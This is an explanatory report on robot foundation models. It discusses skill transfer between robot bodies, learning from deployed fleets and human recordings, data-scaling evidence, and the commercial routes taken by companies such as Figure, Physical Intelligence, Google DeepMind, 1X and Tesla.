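A model can run two different arms only if it can express both arms' actions in the same form. One method is to describe where the gripper should go, since "2 cm forward" means much the same for any arm, while "turn the third joint by 10 degrees" does not. Another is to give the model as many output numbers as the most complicated robot needs and fill the unused ones with zeros for simpler robots.

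The first large test was Open X-Embodiment (2023), in which 34 laboratories pooled over a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot. A model trained on the mixture succeeded about 50% more often, in relative terms, than the methods that laboratories with small data sets had developed for their own robots. In a more revealing experiment, researchers tested Google's robot on skills that appeared only in another robot's data. RT-2 succeeded 27% of the time without the pooled data and 76% with it, and when the researchers removed that other robot's data, success fell to 43%. So skills did transfer between robots, although most of the robots involved were single arms with simple grippers.

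Recent work transfers skills between robots that differ much more. π0.7 folded T-shirts with heavy industrial arms 80% of the time, despite having no folding data for those arms, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. It matched human operators who had an average of 375 hours' experience steering robots but had never folded laundry with those arms. The industrial arms are larger and positioned differently, so the model also had to move differently from the robot in its folding data. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can transfer a skill to a new body without merely repeating recorded motions.

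*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that controls both two-armed robots with grippers and a whole humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2. The humanoid, whose hands each have 22 degrees of freedom, can tie knots and seal a plastic bag. When asked to put a watering can in a bin on a low shelf, it walks to the table, picks up the can, takes a few steps and places it in the bin. A smaller version of the model runs on the robot itself and can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if that robot has a very different shape and sensors. However, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* points out that, by Google DeepMind's own figures, its robots are still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

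Its successor came out in November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the test results. Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids. Depending on the type of task, the success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the baseline, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These improvements are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. The model's 96% success rate in a factory trial is easier to interpret, but Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed the number of attempts.

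Walking may transfer between robot bodies more easily than handling objects does. Researchers at Skild AI trained LocoFormer (2025) by reinforcement learning on a huge variety of computer-generated robots with legs or wheels. It can control real robots it never trained on, without exact measurements of their bodies. It also keeps a long record of what its recent movements did, and uses it to change how it moves when a motor fails or the robot falls. Human demonstrators could not supply this experience, but simulators can, because contact between a foot and the floor is much easier to simulate than contact between fingers and a towel.

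### Entering another home

π0.5's success in unfamiliar homes depended heavily on data from elsewhere. In the first phase of its training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks, such as fixed arms, laboratory robots and the web. Black and colleagues then retrained it without one source at a time. Performance fell considerably without the data from other robots or from fixed arms in many different homes. Leaving out the web data made little difference to the chores overall, but the robot became worse at following instructions that named unfamiliar kinds of object.

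In March 2026 Physical Intelligence added short-term and long-term memory to this line of models, so they could do tasks lasting more than ten minutes. The same month, it added a quick form of reinforcement learning that speeds up precise work after a few hours of practice.

The largest recent test in unfamiliar homes used Figure's Helix 2.5, which the company announced in September 2026. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, describes the design. Humanoids tidied toys, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where Figure had collected no data. The toys, towels and bedding were also absent from the data for those tasks. There was no partial credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure compared two sets of policies with the same architecture and task data. One set started from random weights, and the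 other started from a model pretrained on Index, Figure's data set of people doing everyday activities.

| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

A robot that fails nearly half the time is far from dependable at housework, as Salvador (2026) notes in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. But complete success is a demanding measure. If every toy were equally hard and the failures independent, a 40% success rate with 14 toys would mean that the robot handled each toy correctly about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives about 89% for the towels. So the robot's individual actions may be most reliable when it tidies toys, even though that task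 has the lowest score.

The comparison is cleaner than most in robotics because only the pretraining changed. It shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, which is a weak baseline, but not that it is better than web data or data from other robots. Figure also trained a separate policy for each of the three tasks with data from elsewhere, so the homes and objects were new to the robots, but the chores were not.

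### Learning from people instead of robots

Helix 2.5 is also relevant to whether robots can learn from recordings of humans. This is difficult because a person's hand looks and moves differently from a gripper, and ordinary video contains no motor commands. Researchers can work around the missing commands by tracking the hand and treating its path as if it were a robot's action.

Physical Intelligence studied when recordings of people help a robot learn. Its researchers mixed these recordings with robot data and tested the robot on tasks that appeared only in the human recordings. For example, the robot data might show eggs going into a carton, and the human data might show someone sorting them by colour. With little or no robot pretraining, the human recordings hardly helped, and the model's internal representations of people and robots were quite separate. As the robot pretraining became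 more diverse, the two sets of representations began to overlap without any special technique for aligning them, and the human data roughly doubled performance in these tests.

Figure seems to have worked in the opposite order. Its earlier *Project Go-Big* taught a robot to navigate cluttered rooms using only first-person video recorded by people. Figure then pretrained Helix 2.5 from random weights on human behaviour alone, and added robot data later, when it tuned the model for each task. Perhaps this works because a humanoid with five-fingered hands is closer to a person than Physical Intelligence's grippers are, or because Figure has far more human data. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that none of the tested tasks made up more than 1.9% of the Index data set. It also says that Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, matched the success rate its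 predecessor had achieved at a single, familiar site. Still, Figure's *Introducing Index* calls the data set the largest useful one in the world, so 1.9% of it could be a large amount of data on one task.

### Pretrained models against specialists

Companies choose the tasks and baselines they report, which can favor their own models. The most careful comparison of general and single-task models comes from the Toyota Research Institute. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* (2025) compares a policy pretrained on about 1,700 hours of robot data, much of it from Open X-Embodiment, with policies trained from scratch on one task each. The comparison covers about 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs. In the real tests, the policies ran in random order and the operators didn't know which one was in control, because someone who hopes a policy will succeed can easily place an apple a little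 closer to the gripper.

The large number of runs matters too. With 50 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate can be 14 percentage points too high or too low. Many robotics papers use fewer attempts, so some improvements they report may be due to chance.

After tuning on a particular task, the pretrained policy generally beat the specialist, and by a larger margin when the researchers changed the conditions. It could also match the specialist on new tasks with about a fifth to a third of the data. Without tuning, the policy could do many of the tasks in its training data, but it did not clearly outperform the specialists, partly because it often failed to follow the instruction. The researchers suspected that its small language component caused this failure, which is plausible, since the models from Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind use much larger ones.

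π0.7 did better on this point. The same model, with no further tuning, matched Physical Intelligence's own specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and it was sometimes faster. But the company had first improved each specialist by reinforcement learning, and π0.7's training data included recordings of those specialists at work. One model can therefore hold many expert skills at once, which is useful for a household robot, though somebody still had to develop each skill separately.

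### How much of the generality is tuning

Web pretraining appears to mainly help robots recognize things and understand instructions. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for a predecessor without a web-trained vision-language model. It could also pick out a toy dinosaur when asked for the extinct animal. But its developers found that web data gave the robot no new movements. The π0.5 experiments support the same conclusion. Helix 2.5 used no web-trained vision-language model, yet coped with new homes and objects, perhaps because each policy performed only one chore and so didn't need to understand much language.

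Models learn movements from recordings of robots and, increasingly, of people. Toyota's results are good evidence for this, because its policy used only modest web-trained components and still needed much less data for each new task. Video models may reduce the reliance on these recordings, since they can learn something about movement, such as how cloth folds and water pours, from web data that no robot collected.

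Most models still need tuning for each particular job. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* advertises a model that can complete tasks it hasn't trained on. But customers of the service described in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) collect demonstrations of their task, tune the model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One company spent four days on this to get a robot to smooth the edges of spacers that go into the robot itself. Generalist AI reported in April 2026 that its GEN-1 model reached 99% success on several simple tasks with about an hour of robot data for each. That is far less data than a specialist model used to need, so a foundation model makes narrow robots quicker to produce. But a robot that needs an hour of demonstrations for each new job can't handle a job that nobody expected.

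Coaching might reduce this dependence. After people had talked π0.7 through the air fryer task several times, Physical Intelligence trained a higher-level policy on their instructions. The robot then did the task much better on its own, though no one had steered its arms. This works only if the robot can already carry out each instruction, such as pulling out a basket or picking up a potato. If it can, a person can teach it a new task by describing it, and a sufficiently capable language model could perhaps give the instructions instead.

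## Whether deployed robots can gather the data for generality

Demonstrations are expensive, because somebody has to steer a robot or wear a sensor for every hour of them. Robot companies would rather collect data from machines that customers already pay for. Engineers often call this proposed cycle a data flywheel. As an argument, the deployment loop has three premises:

1. Robots at work produce data that is useful for training.
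2. More of this data gives robots broader skills.
3. Broader skills win robots new kinds of work, which produce new kinds of data.

In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in almost these terms and report testing it on 16 two-armed robots. The robots used one shared policy to practise eight jobs, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and reached an average success rate of 95%. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) goes further. He thinks robots that do specific jobs can spread into related ones until they have collected enough data for general-purpose robots. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package sorters are one of his two main examples.

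Data from deployed robots could lead to general-purpose agency only if it helped robots do a broader range of jobs. Data that only made them better at one job would still be good for business.

### What a robot records at work

A working robot arm can record its camera images, its joint positions, the commands it received and, if somebody supplies a label, whether the job succeeded. Cameras capture more than people might expect. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a test designer who thought that turning a key would require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots turned one without them, after training on more demonstrations.

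Most factory robots produce little data that anyone keeps. Goldberg explains that this is partly because the robots repeat the same weld or paint stroke, so one day's data is much like the next.

Robots with learned policies have a milder form of the same problem. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$, the label on each attempt carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. At 50% success that is one bit, as much as a coin toss, and at 99% it is 0.08. Customers pay for jobs that a robot can already do reliably, so a deployed robot spends most of its day confirming what its policy could do on the first morning.

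Failures and corrections are more informative. When a person takes over by teleoperation, the recording supplies the kind of correction that DAgger relies on. Interventions also mark moments worth studying. Waymo's remote staff guide its cars through unfamiliar circumstances, and Ambi's staff step in when a sorter drops a package, which happens a few times an hour.

### Learning from practice

Physical Intelligence gives the clearest account of how a robot can use its own experience. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) start with a VLA trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They tune it on one job, let it practise, and label each attempt as a success or failure. An expert watches some attempts and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.

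A label for a whole attempt doesn't show which movements helped. The researchers therefore train a second network, the value function $V$, to look at the scene and predict how much longer the job will take. Each time step costs 1 point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty, so $V = -300$ means roughly that 300 steps remain. The advantage of the actions taken over the next $N$ steps is

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

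where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$. Suppose 300 steps remain on a shirt and the robot works for 50 steps. If 230 steps now remain, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot got ahead of schedule. If the shirt slipped and 400 steps remain, it is −50 − 400 + 300 = −150.

The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with a text label marking each action's advantage as positive or negative. Human corrections are always labeled positive. During deployment, the robot always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that went with good progress in training.

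Practice more than doubled successful jobs per hour for espresso and for varied laundry, and it roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The amount of practice was modest. T-shirt folding took two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, with no human corrections, and its hourly output rose by 50%. Box assembly took two rounds of 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Its output fell after the first round but ended at about twice the starting level.

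This is good evidence for the first premise, but people still had to label the attempts and reset the scene. The robots also explored little. They mostly repeated what they already did, with some random variation, so practice is more likely to improve an existing method than to discover a new one.

Another experiment suggests that a robot's own successes aren't enough. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots practised jobs such as packing a phone box. When an attempt failed, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and trained more heavily on what the robots had done in those moments. With data from 96 robots, the success rate for packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3% on two robots that had supplied none.

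With 16 robots, the same method reached 86.7%. Without the search, when the policy copied successful attempts at random, it reached 64.2%, well below where it started. With eight robots, the policy also got worse, even with the search, perhaps because there were too few relevant successes to copy. So a small company can't assume that its first few robots will start the loop.

### Better at the job, or at other jobs?

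All of these robots improved at jobs they had practised. Amin and colleagues tuned a separate specialist for each job, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* also used a separate policy for each. Wang and colleagues used one policy for eight jobs, which shows that several loops can share a model. However, the 95% is an average over those same eight jobs. To test the second premise directly, researchers could train a model with and without data from deployed robots and compare the two versions on a job that none of those robots had done.

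*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to that test. A robot spent two weeks photographing 2,103 shelves in a library of mostly Chinese, Japanese and Korean books. A vision-language model identified the books, and software checked its answers against the library's catalogue, so nobody had to label the pictures by hand. Training on these pictures raised the share of books the model identified correctly from 32.0% to 71.8%. Its scores for reading text unrelated to the library also rose, from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese.

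In this case, data from one narrow job did produce a broader skill, because the robot regularly saw faded and half-hidden print, which is scarce on the web, and the catalogue provided labels with little extra work. But that skill was limited to perception. The arm moved its camera through a fixed list of heights, and the model learned nothing new about movement.

For movement, the largest experiments come from Generalist AI. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and devices handling objects. The company trained versions on different amounts of this data, tuned each on 16 sets of tasks, and found that the error followed a power law,

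$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the amount of pretraining data and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for each set of tasks. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how expensive progress is. If it were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the error, and if it were 0.1, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much.

$L$ measures how far the model's predicted next action is from the recorded one, not whether the robot completes the task. An error of a centimetre hardly matters while a hand crosses the table but matters a great deal when it closes on a glass. But Generalist also found, in blind tests on real robots, that more pretraining raised success rates. The smallest model, with a billion weights, soon stopped benefiting from extra data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

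Later models give better evidence of breadth. Generalist reports 99% success on simple jobs for GEN-1, compared with an average of 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for models with no pretraining. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that can attempt a new job after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Over ten short jobs, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. One version had trained on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, a behavior the company couldn't find in any of its data.

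These results support the claim that more physical data gives broader skill, but not the deployment loop, because hardly any of the data came from robots at work. Generalist says that the base versions of GEN-0 and GEN-1 trained on no robot data, only on recordings from people wearing cheap devices. The company could therefore choose what to record, whereas a deployed robot records whatever its customer needs done. That choice is important because Generalist found that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than its volume.

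### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. The largest robot data set he knew of held about one year. If the field gathered one year of data per year, it would need 100,000 years to catch up. Data sets have since grown to 31 years for GEN-0 and 57 years for GEN-1.

A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. How long it takes to collect depends on how many machines are recording.

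| Who collects | Hours a year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ambi's package robots, at their average pace | 48,000 | 18,000 |
| Generalist, at its late-2025 pace | 520,000 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 73 million | 12 |
| 82,000 robots working 20 hours a day | 599 million | 1.5 |

The last row uses the number of humanoids projected to ship in 2026. Twenty hours a day is optimistic for any of them, but even at five hours a day they would need only about six years. The gap in hours therefore depends mostly on fleet size.

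Hours are a poor measure of variety, though. Ambi's robots gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages, or about seven seconds per package. EgoVerse, one of the collections of first-person video listed in *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026), has less than a hundredth as many hours but covers 1,965 tasks in 240 scenes. Ten thousand sorting robots could fill the whole gap in 12 years with data on sorting alone. A fleet that large is very good at recording rare versions of its own job, since something that happens once in 10,000 hours would turn up 7,300 times a year, but it records nothing about jobs it doesn't do.

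Robots also may not need as many hours of data as language models. The 100,000 years is the time it would take to read and view one kind of model's training data, and there is no obvious way to equate an hour of reading with an hour of folding. GEN-1 had about 0.06% as many hours of data. Goldberg's figure is a useful warning that robot data is scarce, but we can't use it to predict when general-purpose robots will arrive.

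### Data that needs no working robot

The deployment loop also competes with other sources of data. Simulation is the cheapest, but it suits walking better than handling objects. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulation may still have a smaller role in demonstrating tasks to robots. GEN-1.5 was trained without simulated data, yet it could copy some tasks on a real robot after one simulated demonstration.

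YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, over a third of the gap, but two-dimensional video doesn't record exactly where the fingers went. Goldberg doubted that anyone would solve this soon. Head-worn cameras partly avoid the problem, because the wearer's hands stay in view and some headsets track the fingers in three dimensions.

The results so far are encouraging. *EgoScale* (2026) pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person recordings and found that each doubling of the hours reduced the error in predicting people's hand movements by about the same amount. *Motus2* (2026) found the same pattern with recordings from paired cameras.

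Those are prediction errors again, but *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) counted successes on a real robot. It kept the robot data and the amount of training fixed and varied only the human recordings, from none to 7,831 hours in four equal steps. Success rose at every step. Each version had only 80 trials, so any single increase could be luck, but if the recordings made no difference, the five versions would rank in that order only once in 120 times. All four tasks were ones people do with their hands in front of them, so the result may not extend to whole-body work.

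Generated video makes it easy to vary a recorded scene, for example by changing the worktop or the lighting. It helps less with touch and weight. A video model learns how a wet plate slips from its training videos, and if those didn't capture it, generating more video won't add it.

Data from working robots has some advantages over all of these. It comes from the actual gripper under the actual load and includes the policy failures that the company wants to fix, so it is best for the final improvements in reliability. People with cameras can collect more varied data, because they can already cook, pack and mend things, and no robot has to master those tasks first.

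### What vacuums and robotaxis have taught robots

The third premise says that broader skill brings new kinds of work. Robot vacuums and robotaxis have had years to show this.

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, value the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion and note that these machines became ubiquitous despite narrow abilities. A robot vacuum can record floor plans, collisions, wheel slippage and, if it has a camera, images of objects such as socks and cables. These data help it get around furniture. But a machine with only wheels and a brush never picks up a sock, so even a million of them would record nothing about how to grip one. Manufacturers extended vacuums to mopping by adding a pad and a water tank, not by using better data.

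Robotaxis record far richer scenes, with cyclists, roadworks and pedestrians who change direction unexpectedly. Goldberg credits Waymo's loop with new skills such as merging on highways. This is real progress, but only in driving. Some of what a robotaxi's software learns about how people move might help a delivery robot on a pavement. It would help much less in a kitchen, where a robot has to handle objects, because driving involves avoiding them. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

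Neither the vacuum fleet nor the car fleet appears to have supplied the foundation for robots that handle objects. Rivière and Denain report that the leading models start from vision-language models, video generators, simulation and recordings of physical interaction. If large fleets produced generality by themselves, vacuums or cars would probably be on that list.

A defender of the loop could fairly object that these are hard cases, because the robots have no hands and, for most of their history, there was no shared model to carry a lesson from one machine to another. Modern VLAs can combine such lessons, as π0.7 did with the skills of Physical Intelligence's specialists. Ambi is better evidence for the loop, since its sorting data helped it develop robots that stack packages, a very different movement. But stacking still involves the same kinds of warehouse, package and customer.

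The third premise looks weakest on that last point. The loop works only if each job is close enough to the last for the data to help, and valuable enough for somebody to pay for it. But Rivière and Denain find that the robots now handling objects commercially do simple work in controlled places, where purpose-built systems already do well. Success there gets a company into more warehouses, but the variety is in homes, and a home robot has to cope with variety before many people will keep one. Goldberg acknowledges this circular problem, noting that general-purpose robots would collect the right data but don't exist yet.

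People with wearable devices can break the circle by supplying broad data first, leaving robots at work to supply the data for reliability. The general model also needn't belong to the company that owns the robots. Shen Yujun, chief scientist at the robotics company Ant Lingbo, suggested in September 2026 that data from robots in homes, factories and public places could help train the next general-purpose models, as 母 (2026) reports in *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*. A towel-folding company might then sell its recordings and later buy software, also available to all its competitors, that provides the general skill its own robots never developed.

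## The routes companies take from one job to many

A company that wants to build a general-purpose robot has to sell something before the robot is general. Whichever product it starts with, it assumes that product will make the next one easier. It can start with one job in a warehouse and add others, or go straight into homes and have people steer the robot through whatever it can't do. Carmakers hope to reuse what they built for self-driving. Other companies sell only the AI model, for use in anyone's robot, and a few sell devices that see and hear but cannot move.

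### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

Rivière and Denain's assessment for the research institute Epoch AI is the broadest one of what robots could already do. They excluded robots that follow a script or that people steer, looked for the best remaining robot at each of 14 tasks, and placed each task at one of five stages.

| Stage | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
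| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills, under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sort packages on a conveyor; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use, within a small area or scope | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
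| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Pick and place varied items; survey underwater |

Only the last two tasks had reached production, and both are forgiving in some way. A warehouse arm may handle thousands of kinds of object, but it does the same simple thing with each, in a space engineers arranged for it. A submersible that films a pipeline can drift slightly off course without harm.

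Companies rarely showed that a robot's skills transferred to new tasks or settings, and Rivière and Denain advise against assuming transfer that nobody has tested. In most demonstrations, engineers had tuned the robot for one task in one setting. A Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a lockbox and a door, for example, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. Laundry and tidying were the exceptions. The same company's models could fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, but nobody had tested harder variations of these tasks, such as a nearly full dishwasher or food dried onto a plate.

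Some of this is already out of date. In February no robot had closed a rubbish bag. By late July a humanoid running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 could tie one in 44% of attempts, according to Chosun Daily figures repeated by The Next Web. Figure's September trial in 30 unfamiliar homes was also a tougher test of tidying than any in the assessment. Tidying probably still rates as "validated in lab", but there is now much better evidence of transfer to new places. Evidence of transfer to new *tasks* has grown more slowly and still consists mostly of early results, such as the air fryer and the dustpan.

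### One job in a factory or warehouse, then others

The case for starting in industry is that the company can control the lighting, the floor and the objects, and the customer will pay for one job if the robot does it well enough. The robot then earns money while its makers work on the next job.

Amazon has followed this route the longest. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, whose low wheeled robots carry shelves of goods to workers, and it now has more than a million robots, most of them with little autonomy. Vulcan, the arm on which the production rating for warehouse picking is based, takes items out of storage pods and stows them in compartments, adjusting its grip for a hardback book or a bag of sweets. It handles each item at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't complete a task. But it works in an area without people and can barely move from its spot.

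Amazon's fleet has therefore become broader mainly because the company kept adding different machines, each built for one job. This arrangement resembles the one Drexler describes. Amazon may now be trying something more general. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported in December 2026 that the company had built a robot model with 62 billion weights and was running it on 500 robots, about one in 2,000 of those it owns.

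Agility Robotics sells Digit, a two-legged robot whose best-documented job is moving plastic containers. By April 2026 it had moved more than 100,000 of them for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). The farm-equipment maker AGCO has agreed to put Digits on the production floor of a Kansas factory in 2027. Agility listed its shares in November 2026. In *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, the Bloomberg columnist Thomas Black (2026) finds in the company's first disclosures that the newest Digits charge faster and work longer between charges, but that their high cost is still an obstacle. GXO also has an agreement for Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, which depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up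 to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Figure has moved its robots through several jobs. They spent about eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where by Figure's account they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. The company then showed an hour of uncut video of a humanoid sorting packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, though about four times more slowly than an average person. After that it turned to housework, such as making beds. Figure pretrained its household model on recordings of people, so the factory work wasn't the model's foundation, though it may have taught the company a great deal about motors, wiring and customers.

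DYNA Robotics, a less famous company, gives a clearer example of a robot's range of work widening. Its first model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. DYNA's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months. An improved model learned to fold shirts of different sizes and fabrics, which widened the range of work, though all of it was still folding. Paying customers still used the model only for towels and napkins when Rivière and Denain wrote.

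In the best-publicised industrial test of 2026, Google DeepMind and Apptronik put Apollo 2 humanoids on working Mercedes-Benz car lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and placed them in a container in the same order. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the whole job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the robots succeeded 96% of the time, and that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance had improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only a little when the robots moved to the real line.

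That small drop is the most encouraging part, because many good laboratory results haven't held up in factories. The 96% needs more caution, since 凤凰网 notes that the companies called the trial a proof of concept and didn't disclose how long the task took or how fast the line ran. Its meaning also depends on what counted as one success. If it was a single bracket and a car needs ten, only $0.96^{10}$, or about 66%, of the sets would be right, assuming independent errors. If it was a whole set, a line that builds 1,000 cars a day would get 40 sets wrong. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots exceed 99% and may reach 99.9%.

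Google DeepMind describes its aims in much larger terms. Parada called Gemini Robotics 2, the July model, a milestone towards "solving AGI in the physical world". Less than four months later, its successor was sorting brackets in a trial. Even a general model has to do particular jobs, and sorting brackets is a sensible choice. But the trial tested whether robots could do one job after weeks of preparation. If each new job takes three or four weeks, a factory could add about fifteen a year. That would be an excellent business, but people would still have to choose and prepare every job.

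### The home first, with a person in reserve

Other companies go straight to the home. They reason that a robot trained only in tidy places will never learn to handle untidy ones, and that householders are easier to please than factory managers. A robot can take half an hour to fold the laundry while its owner is at work or asleep. When it gets stuck, a remote operator can take over, and the company keeps the recording for training.

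1X, a company with roots in Norway, is the clearest example. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid, for $20,000 or about $500 a month. For chores NEO can't do alone, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely. When the Wall Street Journal tried the robot before the launch, a person controlled it during every chore. Rivière and Denain also thought NEO's plant-watering demonstration did not look autonomous.

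Whether this can work as a business depends on how quickly the operators become unnecessary. Suppose a NEO works two hours a day, or 60 hours a month, and an operator costs $20 an hour. Steering it the whole time would cost $1,200 a month, but the subscription is only $500. That pays for 25 hours of steering, about 42% of the total, and leaves nothing for the robot, repairs or other expenses. If the robot needed an operator only 10% of the time, the operator would cost $120 a month, which a company could probably afford. The plan therefore works only if the robot becomes mostly autonomous within a few years. Until then, a company that has sold thousands of robots loses more money the more its customers use them.

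1X designed NEO for the home, but in December 2025 it announced that it would also supply up to 10,000 of the robots between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT. These are mainly for manufacturing and logistics, so NEO could end up in the same warehouses as Digit.

Loki Robotics is between the two routes. Its wheeled robots clean campuses and offices, which are more varied than a warehouse but less private than a home. The company says the robots worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, and that many unusual situations needed teleoperation. One robot could take a rubbish bag down in the lift, at about a tenth of human speed, but it couldn't tie the bag because it had only one arm.

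Figure's test in unfamiliar homes is the best evidence for this route, but its robots completed only 56% of their trials. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market at around $20,000. A professional cleaner costs an average of $175 a visit in the United States, so a household that hires one weekly would recover that price in a little over two years. The assessment puts the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000.

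*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a worse result than Figure's: Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. The two results come from different tasks, so comparing them can't show progress over time. Both fall far short of what somebody would accept from a $20,000 appliance that handles their glasses.

### From cars to other robots

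Tesla announced its humanoid in August 2021. Elon Musk said that Tesla was already arguably the world's biggest robotics company, because its cars were "semi-sentient robots on wheels", and that it made sense to put the same technology into a human shape. A car company does have many of the things needed to build a humanoid, including cameras, chips, batteries, computers for training large networks, and factories that can make complicated machines cheaply by the million.

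Tesla's website describes its Optimus robot as a "general purpose, bi-pedal, autonomous humanoid robot". In January 2025 Musk expected several thousand to be doing useful work in Tesla's factories by the end of that year. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and not doing a significant amount of factory work. Tesla is converting part of its plant in Fremont, California, to make the robots, and HumanoidMegaHub's December 2026 news summary lists them as shipping in 2027.

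The published demonstrations are modest too. In one that Rivière and Denain examined, Optimus picked up a full rubbish bag, opened the lid of an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in. It didn't take the bag out of an indoor bin or tie it, and it didn't have to walk anywhere. The demonstration took place in a training warehouse.

Xpeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, follows the same reasoning with a humanoid called IRON, which uses the company's own car chips. When Xpeng presented the latest version in November 2025, it planned mass production by the end of 2026. IRON would first work as a guide, receptionist and shop assistant, rather than in factories or homes. The chief executive, He Xiaopeng, explained that the robot's hands had worn out in about a month in screw-fastening trials, and that homes were too varied for an early product.

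Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, is moving into humanoid robots through an acquisition rather than by extending its own driving technology. In January 2026 it agreed to buy Mentee Robotics, a humanoid company, for about $900 million.

So far, mostly components and manufacturing skill have moved from cars to humanoids, with little sign that abilities have moved too. Optimus's understanding may come from a language model instead. Musk has described Grok, a model from his company xAI, as the future "orchestration layer" for Optimus, meaning that it would decide what the robots should do. If that works, much of Optimus's generality will come from training on text, while its motors and assembly line will come from the car business.

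### One model for many bodies

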